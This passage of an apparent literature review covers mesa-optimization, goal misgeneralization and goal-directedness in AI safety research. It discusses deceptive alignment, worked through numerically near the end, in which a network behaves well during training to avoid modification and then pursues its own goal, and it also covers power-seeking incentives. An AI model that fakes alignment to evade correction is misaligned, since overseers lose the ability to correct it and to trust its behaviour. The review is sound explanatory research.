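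Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to illustrate other ways of being pseudo-aligned. One robot's objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A second robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds a potted plant and can vacuum up the soil. A third aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. It will stop cleaning once it learns that the dirt still exists, so better knowledge makes its behaviour worse. They worried most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer knows enough about the base objective to act on it during training, and does so to avoid being modified so that it can pursue its own objective later.

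### Evolution as a base optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues also explain their vocabulary through biology. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Human brains, however, run their own searches. People generally don't explicitly value the spread of their genes, and some decide not to have children. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from evolution's.

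The analogy suggests why training might favour a proxy, meaning a different objective that usually goes along with the base objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It is much more efficient for evolution to build in an aversion to pain, which does part of the calculation in advance and leaves the brain free to plan.

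Hubinger and colleagues offered the analogy with evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that a mesa-optimizer can exist. They wrote in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they did not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". Two years later, Hubinger called humans a relatively non-central example of a mesa-optimizer and warned that people go astray by thinking too much about them. Whether humans fit the definition at all also came to be disputed.

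### When training should favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offered a small mathematical model of when gradient descent would produce a network that searches, a question the analogy leaves open. Performing well requires picking good behaviour out of a great many possibilities. Training can do this beforehand by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it by searching as it runs. The model measures both kinds of selection in Yudkowsky's bits.

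Suppose an environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let P be the base optimizer's total optimization power in bits, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the optimization power that the trained network applies by searching in each instance. Let f(x) be the optimization power that the base optimizer needs to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

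After paying f(x), the base optimizer has P − f(x) left for tuning heuristics. Heuristics for one instance are no help in another, so it has to divide this remainder among all N, which leaves (P − f(x))/N for each. The network doesn't have to divide its search in the same way, because it can direct all x bits at whichever instance it is facing. Each instance therefore gets a total of (P − f(x))/N + x. If training settles on the amount of search that makes this total largest, then

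x\* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x],

with the restriction that f(x) can't exceed P. For a smooth cost that rises ever more steeply, we can find the maximum by setting the derivative to zero, which gives f′(x\*) = N as long as the budget allows it. There is an intuitive reason for this. Another bit of heuristics in every instance costs N bits of training, whereas another bit of search costs f′(x) once and then helps everywhere. It pays to add search until f′(x) has risen to N.

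Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If, for illustration, f(x) = 5x² and P = 1,000, then f′(x) = 10x, so x\* = N/10 until the budget runs out at 5x² = 1,000, or x ≈ 14.1.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x\*) | Training spent on search, f(x\*) | Heuristics per instance | Total per instance | Share from search | Total if training bought no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 99.5 | 100.5 | about 1% | 100 |
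| 100 | 10 | 500 | 5 | 15 | two thirds | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 14.1 | 1,000 | 0 | about 14.1 | all of it | 1 |

With 10 instances, search adds only half a bit to what heuristics alone could achieve. With 1,000 instances, heuristics alone would supply one bit per instance, and search supplies about fourteen times as much. This illustrates the argument that the more varied the environment, the more training gains from producing a network that can work out what to do on the spot.

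Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It assumes that training finds the best split between search and heuristics, and it puts no limit on x apart from the training budget, although a real network can do only a limited amount of computation. N is also vague, because an environment can be varied in its details but uniform in its broad features. The assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy seems to favor search the most. For example, the rule of keeping one hand on the wall works in every maze without loops, so training needs to find it only once.

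The model also assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justified this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. One objection is that good searchers are rarely so general, because they usually rely on knowledge of their domain to choose which options to try first and which to ignore. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the network contains no loops, and a searcher has to be built for such networks to exploit this. Hubinger and colleagues granted that f wouldn't be completely independent of the environment, but they thought the model would hold as long as environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to obtain a searcher.

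Suppose instead that f(x) grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = Nx²/2, which is the same as before when N is 10. Then x\* is 1 for 10, 100 or 1,000 instances, so the network does no more searching as the number of instances grows. Search still supplies a growing share of the total, up to two thirds at 1,000, but only because the heuristics contribute less. The model therefore gives a reason to expect more search in more varied environments if searchers are fairly general, but much less reason if they aren't.

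### Other pressures for and against search

Some tasks don't require search. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few simple rules, so training need not produce one that searches. The best chess and Go programs in 2019, by contrast, combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought a plain DQN would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, at least with a realistic amount of computing power. They also suggested that building in a search by hand might make a network less likely to develop its own.

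A second consideration is compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can describe complicated behaviour very briefly. A list of the turns needed to get through a maze grows with the maze, but a general path-finding algorithm stays the same size. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single long maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. But a compact searcher is slower than a huge lookup table, as Hubinger explained on AXRP, because it has to work through the options whenever it needs an answer.

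Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may fail to find a search algorithm even if the algorithm is short and effective. Half of a search algorithm may be useless, in which case no series of small improvements would lead to the whole. Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of reachability. They expected searchers to be easier to reach in networks that are more flexible or have memory. A recurrent network, for example, carries some of its activations forward from one time step to the next, so it doesn't have to finish a long computation before each output.

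Penalizing computing time should have the opposite effect, because it favours heuristics prepared in advance over search at run time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already asked in *Open question* whether the smallest possible circuits are free of "daemons", an earlier name for much the same danger. Hubinger and colleagues turned his question into a conjecture, which they labelled speculative, that a circuit of logic gates that solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or layers can't be a mesa-optimizer.

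Hubinger later argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that a penalty on computing time wouldn't guarantee safety. For tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples", the quickest way to handle enough of them might be to run a learning algorithm, which is a search through models. Even if that search is as fast as possible, the model it finds need not be fast, and it might behave deceptively. One commenter doubted the premise, since a minimal circuit could contain the search's results instead of running the search. Hubinger replied that this becomes implausible when there are very many tasks. For example, it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter still suspected that good heuristics would be faster than learning. Hubinger's argument depends on the fastest solution involving search,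 which neither side proved or disproved.

Penalizing time has another drawback. If a mesa-optimizer does arise, it can save time by pursuing a convenient proxy instead of working out what serves the base objective. A penalty meant to prevent search could therefore make any mesa-optimizer that still arises more likely to be pseudo-aligned.

### What Hubinger and colleagues conceded

Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative and gave no example of a network that had become a mesa-optimizer by accident. They expected this to happen mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought the nearest existing cases were networks trained on many different tasks that seemed to have learned a learning procedure. In 2021, Hubinger said on AXRP that he had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most weren't. Researchers later found more direct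 evidence of search inside some trained networks.

They also conceded that no definition of "optimizer", including their own, was "general and precise". Because of this, and because neural networks are difficult to interpret, it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. The lack of a formal specification also made it harder to build software that could automatically check a network for dangerous optimization.

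"Risks from Learned Optimization" states its most important reservation in a footnote. The paper's ultimate concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and it assumes that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. The footnote calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Search might not be sufficient, because a network could run many small searches with different criteria that don't add up to an overall aim. It might not be necessary either, if a large enough collection of heuristics can pursue one outcome consistently across new situations, as OpenAI Five appeared to do within its game.

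## 2019–2022: Objections to the search definition

Hubinger and colleagues had left open whether a system has to search to pursue an unsafe objective. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett argued that it doesn't, and described a small network that could pursue the wrong thing without searching. He also wrote that the definition of a mesa-optimizer clearly excludes humans, its own model case, because most of the optimization that people do is implicit.

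### Keys and chests

Barnett's small network plays a game he had designed earlier. An agent moves around a maze with keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping onto it, any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In the training mazes, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that heads for every key will come across chests on the way and score well. The test mazes have many keys and few chests. There, an agent seeking chests would leave most of the keys alone, while one seeking keys would go on collecting keys it has no use for. Barnett compared this to people, who crave calories because their ancestors were short of them and still crave them when food is plentiful.

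An agent can play the training mazes well with a very simple rule: move towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall. A feedforward network, which passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, could learn this rule. Its only step that looks like selection is the last one, where it takes the action with the largest output. Barnett thought the rule was a better description of such a network than "optimizer". Yet in a maze full of keys, the network would behave just as a key-maximizer does.

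*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reported the yellow-gem experiment, also tested Barnett's game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. A rule like "move towards anything that looks like a key" easily explains this mistake, but an agent that searches with a poor model of the maze could make it too.

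Barnett wanted a term for the danger that didn't presuppose a mechanism, and chose "malign generalization". It occurs when a system trained on one objective brings about something else when deployed, with a result so bad that its users would have preferred it to fail completely. Barnett credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, and Hubinger traced it back to Paul Christiano.

### Do people search?

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that humans fail the definition, since the 9/11 attackers had surely searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an objective. Barnett granted that someone who lists their options in a spreadsheet, writes down the costs and picks the cheapest would count, and that terrorist organizations might deliberate in this way. But he had in mind more typical activities, such as walking around, looking for food or doing a job. He suspected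 that a brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have narrowed the options.

Another commenter replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment planning her escape. Carol reads and socializes, though she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for the remaining hour. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail, a chance of 1 in 100,000. Bob will eventually arrange for all five to fail at once, and Alice will do so somewhat sooner. A prison architect should therefore treat Bob like Alice, even though he spends most of the day like Carol.

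The story shows that a system can search only occasionally and still be dangerous because of that search. The definition doesn't require a system to search all the time, so humans can satisfy it. But the story doesn't resolve the case of the network that heads for the nearest key, because that network has no period of planning.

Rohin Shah, who agreed with Barnett, distinguished three levels of worry. The most general is that a network might go wrong in new situations in any harmful way. The middle level is that it might go wrong in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal that differs from the base objective. The most specific is that it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah feared that most readers of *Risks from Learned Optimization* worried about the most specific level, and he wanted them to worry about the middle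 one. He thought this mattered in practice because researchers who expect an explicit objective will build tools to read it out of a network's weights, and he doubted that such tools would work on a system like Bob.

Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, largely accepted this and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He cared about the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward used in training, whatever the right description of the agent is. He wrote this as "Mesa≠Base", and noted that it makes sense even if goals are only what the intentional stance attributes. But he thought that discussing only malign generalization would be too limiting, because he expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured. Barnett replied that a wrong view leads to wrong inferences, and that a plain description of the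 failure is safer until somebody has a better one.

Mikulik's concession also affects the definition of the mesa-objective, which in the 2019 paper is the criterion that a network's search uses. Without the search, something else has to distinguish a network's own goal from its behavioural objective, and Mikulik didn't say what.

### What counts as explicit

Wei Dai also asked what "explicitly represented" meant, and why an objective shouldn't count if a brain encodes it in the connections of a neural network. Barnett answered that information is explicit if someone could extract it easily, and predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

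A program that plays the chest game might contain a line that sets its score to the number of chests opened, and anyone can read that objective in the code. A DQN's Q-values are spread over many weights, and nobody could write them down as a formula, but engineers know which outputs are the scores and can look up the score of any action in any situation. With a brain, it isn't even clear which signals to read. Mikulik thought that a DQN might count as a rudimentary optimizer because it has these scores and picks the action with the highest one, though he later added that he was quite confused about its status. Other training methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the resulting agent needn't represent an objective.

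One problem with Barnett's test is that how easily someone can extract an objective depends on their tools, so a better brain scanner could make people count as optimizers. Filan had objected to the same kind of result, in which a chess program stopped being an optimizer because somebody obtained its code. It seems better to ask whether one part of a system computes a score and another part uses it to choose, however hard this is to discover. But then "explicitly" adds little to the definition, because anything that compares options has to compute something to compare them by.

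Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether humans are a central example of optimizers under the definition, and whether most mesa-optimizers would represent their objectives about as explicitly as humans do. Mikulik thought the answer depended on how engineers build AI. If progress comes mainly from larger networks with a simple, uniform structure, he expected them to represent objectives much as people do. If it comes from elaborate designs whose parts have assigned roles, he expected more explicit objectives. He tentatively preferred the elaborate designs for safety, but thought the uniform ones would perform better with enough computing power.

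Even gradient descent fits the search definition awkwardly, because it arguably has no objective of its own. It lowers whatever function a programmer gives it and does nothing without one. We can avoid this problem by applying the word "optimizer" to a particular training run, in which the loss is fixed. The same solution may not work for a trained network. Suppose a network learns to find a route to whichever square the user marks on a maze. It searches for options that score well on an objective, and it represents that objective while it searches, but the objective changes with every request. The network therefore has no lasting mesa-objective to compare with the base objective.

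### A lander that heads for red

Wei Dai had asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and Barnett admitted he hadn't given one. He tried to do so in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), which describes an agent that lands a spacecraft on the moon. In training, the landing pad is always red, but the pair of flags around it is what actually defines it as a landing pad. The agent learns a short list of rules. If there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red is to the right, it swaps the two figures, and if the red is directly below, it runs both at 35%. When it later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it steers competently into the crater.

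We could say that the lander is mistaken about where the pad is. Barnett pointed out that it is correct about where the red ground is, so we could equally say that it has a different goal. Either way, we can't count on the lander to correct itself as it learns more about the world.

Three rules for controlling thrusters pose no threat, so Barnett argued that the same design could become very capable. The rules could call on powerful subroutines, such as a theorem prover or a program that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but the failure would still come from the outer list of rules picking the wrong subroutine for the situation.

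Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that depends on the situation, and that such an objective would be fairly easy to read. Barnett argued that when someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, it seems unnatural to say that they are maximizing a function made up of both. Hubinger was more worried about agents whose objectives change as a result of their own optimization, as people's seem to. He also still thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett's example doesn't refute that, since its capable version gets its abilities from subroutines that search, but it does show that the failure can come from a part of the system that doesn't search.

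### One chance to act

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski questioned the restriction to search soon after the definition appeared. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argued that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process, such as gradient descent during training, can try an option, see how good it is and try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets only one chance. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and every turn affects which turns it can make next.

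Yudkowsky's measure suits selection, because the options are given and we can compare the chosen option with one picked at random. For a missile, we have to decide which paths it might have taken instead, which raises the problem of default distributions again.

The search definition covers selection but not control. Demski thought this excluded some impressive systems. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves difficult things in varied conditions, although no part of it seems to represent a target. A missile might have a simple model of where its target is and calculate its steering from a formula, such as turning at a fixed multiple of the rate at which the direction to the target is changing. That takes one multiplication and no comparison of alternatives, so the missile would have no goal in the 2019 sense. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a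 real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski noted that putting a search inside is the best way engineers know to build a powerful controller, but he thought that systems start to seem like agents before they contain a search.

A controller of this kind could be badly misaligned. If training had fitted its steering to the wrong target, it would pursue that target as effectively as a missile does. Demski expected that it wouldn't carry out an explicitly planned betrayal, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, because that requires thinking ahead, but he cautioned that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident. He also pointed out that a penalty on computing time, which might discourage search, would do nothing against a controller that spends no time searching.

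One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that they had focused on search because a system that selects will still pick something that scores well on its objective when given a very unfamiliar input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He doubted that simple formulas could guide a rocket that also had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures, but acknowledged that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, did well in complex games without a built-in search.

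Another commenter objected to treating control as the weaker option. Heating a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F doesn't require trying out sequences of switching the heater on and off, because the heater should stay on until the water is warm enough. On this view, people search when they don't yet know what to do and build a controller once they do. Demski answered that chess programs still have to search even though the rules of chess are completely known. Still, the hot tub example shows that a system may lack a search because somebody has already done the searching.

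### Work done in advance

Beren Millidge described how training can do this work for a neural network in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out an answer afresh for each case, as a chess program does when it looks ahead from the current position. An amortised optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions and then applies it to new problems. In symbols, with x for the problem and y for a possible answer,

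direct: answer(x) = the y with the lowest cost C(x, y);

amortised: answer(x) = f(x; φ), where training chose the weights φ to bring f's answers close to known solutions.

"Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps per maze and a trained network takes 10. Solving 10,000 mazes by search, to give the network examples to learn from, takes 10 million steps. The network then saves 990 steps on each later maze, so the total saved reaches 10 million after about 10,000 more mazes, not counting the computation used for training.

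A commenter on Millidge's post gave an example in which both kinds of optimization use the same score. Suppose developers have a model that rates a chatbot's answers. They can have the chatbot write many answers to each question and return the one with the highest rating, or they can use the ratings to train the chatbot until its first answer usually rates well. Only the first method compares options when somebody asks a question.

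Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used learned estimates to choose which moves its search should examine and to judge the resulting positions. Millidge thought people are hybrids too, acting automatically in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and they have the energy, much as in the experiments on habits.

Millidge expected the difference between direct and amortized optimizers to matter for safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one is limited by how well the function it learned generalizes from its training data. He concluded that amortized systems are probably much safer, and that their main risk is generalizing wrongly. One commenter objected that a system isn't benign just because it has learned a distribution of solutions, since almost anything can be described that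 way. The agent that collected useless keys, an amortized optimizer by Millidge's account, still pursued the wrong thing.

In Millidge's terms, mesa-optimization happens when training an amortised function produces a direct optimizer inside it. He thought this would be hard in networks with a fixed number of layers and no way to branch. Another commenter doubted that anyone knew what a network needs to do direct optimization. Researchers later found evidence of planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

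### Choosing among three options

Barnett's picture of the brain, in which heuristics suggest a few options and a comparison picks one, doesn't fit neatly on either side. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), by a blogger called DragonGod, recommends treating direct and amortised optimization as two ends of a spectrum. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits gives a rough idea of where such a system would fall. Suppose heuristics narrow a million possible actions to the best three, and the system then picks the best by comparing them. The heuristics contribute about 18.3 bits and the comparison about 1.6, or 8% of the total. The search definition still counts the system as an optimizer, because it sets no minimum number of options.

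However, the share of bits is a poor guide to the system's goal. If all three options are routes to keys, the comparison can only make the agent better or worse at getting keys. If one leads to a key, one to a chest and one to the exit, a comparison that supplies the same 1.6 bits determines which of them the agent pursues. To predict what such a system will do, a researcher would have to know which options the heuristics propose and how the system compares them.

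### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on agents that competently pursue the wrong target uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a feedforward network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

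Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than a player that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and define it by behaviour. To qualify, an agent must earn little reward while acting in a way that is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device with fixed responses. They say that this can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't demonstrate it. Nobody had established that the network searched, and a rule for running right and jumping over obstacles could produce all the behaviour they observed.

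Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a part of the network that resembles an explicit objective. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Someone looking inside this agent for its objective might well have chosen the critic and would then have predicted the wrong behaviour.

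## 2020–2021: Lists of abilities, including attention to large-scale consequences

Richard Ngo agreed with Hubinger and colleagues that a definition of goal-directedness should describe what happens inside a system. In 2020 he called their definition a promising start, but objected that it groups "local" optimizers such as gradient descent with planners such as people. He instead proposed six abilities that a system can have to varying degrees. One of them, scale, is how distant in time and space a consequence can be and still affect the system's choices. Scale bears most directly on power-seeking, and Ngo kept it when he later shortened the list.

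### Local search and planning

Ngo didn't say much about what makes an optimizer local, but a simple example can illustrate the idea. A walker starts at the first of seven points on a path, with heights of 5, 3, 4, 6, 2, 0 and 1, and wants to get as low as possible. In thick fog, he can compare only neighbouring points, so he steps down from 5 to 3 and stops because the next point is higher. With a map, he can compare whole routes, so he climbs over the 6 and ends at 0.

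Both walkers search for options that score well on height, so both are optimizers in the 2019 sense. Gradient descent, in its simplest form, works like the walker in the fog. The walker with the map accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and power-seeking usually requires this, because earning money or winning people's trust takes effort before it brings any benefit. Gradient descent also predicts nothing beyond the function it is lowering, so it can't account for the chance that somebody will stop the training run.

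Ngo rejected behavioural accounts for two other reasons. The intentional stance works on people and familiar machines because we already know roughly which goals they are likely to have, but we have no such knowledge about a neural network with a trillion weights. A system may also choose poor actions for reaching its goal, and its behaviour can then suggest the wrong goal.

### Six abilities

Ngo calls a system self-aware if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model could learn a great deal of physics from abstract data without having any representation of itself or its outputs.

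Planning means considering a wide range of possible action sequences, including long ones. A system can fall short of this by considering only a restricted kind of plan, such as "solve this subproblem, then the next one".

Ngo uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes, not the view in moral philosophy about which actions are right. Someone who keeps a promise without considering the consequences isn't being consequentialist at that moment. One reader of Ngo's list thought that people depart from consequentialism much more widely, because they also act from habit, instinct and imitation of others.

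Scale means that a system's choice of plan depends partly on the plans' effects over large distances and long times. Ngo required only that differences in expected large-scale outcomes sometimes change what the system does now. A system without this ability ignores whatever happens after its task ends or outside its surroundings.

Coherence means that the whole system works to carry out the one plan it judges best. People lack coherence when their impulses conflict with their considered aims, and a group can lack it when its members want different things. Ngo required a system to keep the same goal for more than a few minutes, but not forever.

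Flexibility is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change. The maze robot that kept walking into the moved wall lacked this ability. Another system might be good at carrying out a plan it is given but unable to rethink the plan when it fails.

Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), compared the abilities to sliders, some of which might be set low in a given system. This comparison is useful only if the abilities can vary independently. Ngo told Filan that he largely shared Yudkowsky's view that in extremely intelligent systems, it becomes very hard to keep reasoning about means and ends from being applied to people. But he doubted that the abilities are so closely linked in systems only somewhat better than people at work such as research. Humans evolved to be comparatively good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but not at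 mathematics, so AI systems might surpass people at mathematics first.

In 2020 he had argued that these abilities don't come automatically with intelligence and that training has to select for them. He also gave the opposing argument that, in a complex environment with competitors, training will favour agents that consider more plans over a longer time than their rivals, and that companies will want such agents because they are more useful.

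### A calculator, a navigator and a question-answering system

Ngo thought a calculator probably has none of the six abilities. He called a satellite navigation system consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, and said it might have some of the other abilities to a slight degree. He thought a question-answering system could lack either planning or consequentialism.

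| Ability | Calculator | Satellite navigator | Question-answering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | None, unless it models the traffic its advice creates | None, if its picture of the world leaves it out |
| Planning | None | Compares many plans, all of them routes | None, or only steps towards an answer |
| Consequentialism | None | Picks the route with the earliest predicted arrival | None, if it outputs the likeliest answer whatever the effect |
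| Scale | None | One journey | One answer |
| Coherence | Nothing to unify | High | Probably high within one answer |
| Flexibility | None | Changes the route when traffic changes | May try another approach to the question |

The navigator fully meets the 2019 definition, since it searches through routes and contains a formula for travel time. But nobody expects it to try to reduce travel time by getting a new motorway built. Ngo's list explains why. The navigator's plans consist only of routes, and it doesn't take into account anything that happens after arrival.

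The navigator is very flexible about roads but about nothing else, so its flexibility score in the table depends on the range of circumstances the scorer has in mind. Ngo's "slightly" presumably compares it with a person.

Another reader objected that planning and consequentialism together seem to amount to the search definition, because the system still needs a way to judge plans. Ngo replied that he required only a representation of how good the choices are, rather than an explicit objective function, and that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

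### What a resource is worth

Suppose an agent can buy a resource, such as a second computer. It costs 10 units of whatever the agent values and returns 1 unit per step, from the next step on, forever. The agent discounts the future, so that a unit received t steps from now counts as γᵗ. The returns are then worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 9, which is less than the price, so the agent declines. If γ is 0.99, it comes to 99, so the agent buys. Both agents compare the same two options, predict the same consequences and pick the higher total, but they give different weight to later steps.

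The agent is indifferent at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Agents with discounts of 0.90 and 0.91 would make opposite choices here, although they might look alike in most other tasks. This threshold also depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can earn 2 units per step from the same computer values it at 18 with a discount of 0.9, so the impatient agent now buys it too. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that short-term objectives weaken the incentive to gain power, but that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

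Resources can be useful even within a single game. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. But the hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and then learned to take the seekers' ramp before the chase began. Controlling the blocks helped the hiders before the game ended, so the agents didn't need goals that extended beyond it.

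A defender of the 2019 definition could reply that the discount belongs to the objective, so a full description of a system's mesa-objective would include it. That seems right, but we can't predict which agent will buy the computer just from knowing that both are optimizers. An agent's reach can also be short because its search is short. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead sees returns of at most 10 for a price of 10, so it gains nothing by buying, even if it doesn't discount. It will start buying if an engineer extends its search to twenty steps, but a longer search won't change what the agent with a discount of 0.9 does.

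### Whether small goals grow

Ngo didn't expect training tasks to match the scale and duration of all the real-world tasks people want done, so training wouldn't directly select for very large-scale goals. He still thought such goals might well appear. People evolved in small groups, without significant selection for caring about events centuries later or on the other side of the world, yet some spend their lives trying to influence both. He argued that an agent's goals are made of its concepts, which generalize to new cases. For example, an agent rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many as possible, and then encounter a world with far more of them.

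*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, later revised) turned the earlier list into two definitions. A network plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A goal is broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. These definitions keep planning, consequentialism and scale. The paper treats a system's knowledge of its own situation separately and drops the coherence requirement, since a network may have several conflicting goals.

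They illustrate the first definition with PlaNet, an agent that learns one model to predict what follows from its actions and another to predict reward. It generates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward for each over a fixed number of steps, and uses the totals to find better sequences. If its reward model has learned to represent outcomes in the environment, those outcomes are its goals. The fixed number of steps limits the scale of these goals, even if the rest of the system could support longer-term ones.

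Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT as evidence that goals can broaden. OpenAI trained this language model to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French, apparently because it had learned something about obedience that didn't depend on the language. They add that networks trained on short algorithmic problems often solve longer ones. Both results show behaviour carrying over to unfamiliar tasks, but they are weaker evidence about attention to large-scale consequences, because a network can solve a longer problem without giving any weight to what happens afterwards.

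Their argument from simplicity is more direct. Training tends to favour simple networks, and "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". If so, training would tend to favour goals without such limits.

Ngo himself had given a reason to doubt this in 2020, when a reader reminded him of the thought experiment in which an AI, asked to settle a mathematical conjecture, converts the solar system into computers. The reader took this to show that even modest goals give a reason to seek power. Ngo answered that the thought experiment skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. A system that gets reward for solving problems, and never has a chance to seize resources in training, might learn to solve them by any means, or only by thinking about them. He compared this with wanting to put a cup on a table. If he found that he had to bring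 about world peace first, he would give up rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal, because the goal came with a context that no longer applied. On this view, goals normally have limits, and a goal without them is the special case. Another reader thought that the two possible systems in Ngo's example have the same goal and differ in how much agency they have. The disagreement is partly about words, but it shows that scale can't be cleanly assigned to either the goal or the planner.

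Yudkowsky has argued that limits of this kind won't last as systems become more rational. Suppose a system gets a utility of 1 if the cup is on the table and 0 otherwise, and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Checking with a better camera might raise that to 99.9%, which increases expected utility by 0.009. If using the camera sacrifices nothing the system values, the system will use it, then go on to larger measures for smaller gains. Ngo replied that an agent need not think in these terms. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that one arrives, but most people just order one. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows for an expected utility maximizer with no penalty for effort, but whether training produces anything close to that is an open question.

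Training might also remove narrow goals and leave broad ones. Suppose a network's goal assigns 1 unit of value to every step on which it does something its trainers don't want. If it misbehaves during training, gradient descent changes it after one step and it gains nothing more by its original goal. If it behaves well for all 30 steps of training, it can misbehave on every step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, misbehaving at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9³⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.42, so the network misbehaves and training corrects it. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth about 74, so the network behaves well until training is over. Ngo and colleagues describe this case, without the numbers, as an example of the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. The case requires a network that already has an unwanted goal and can predict how training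 would change it.

### Knowing about power

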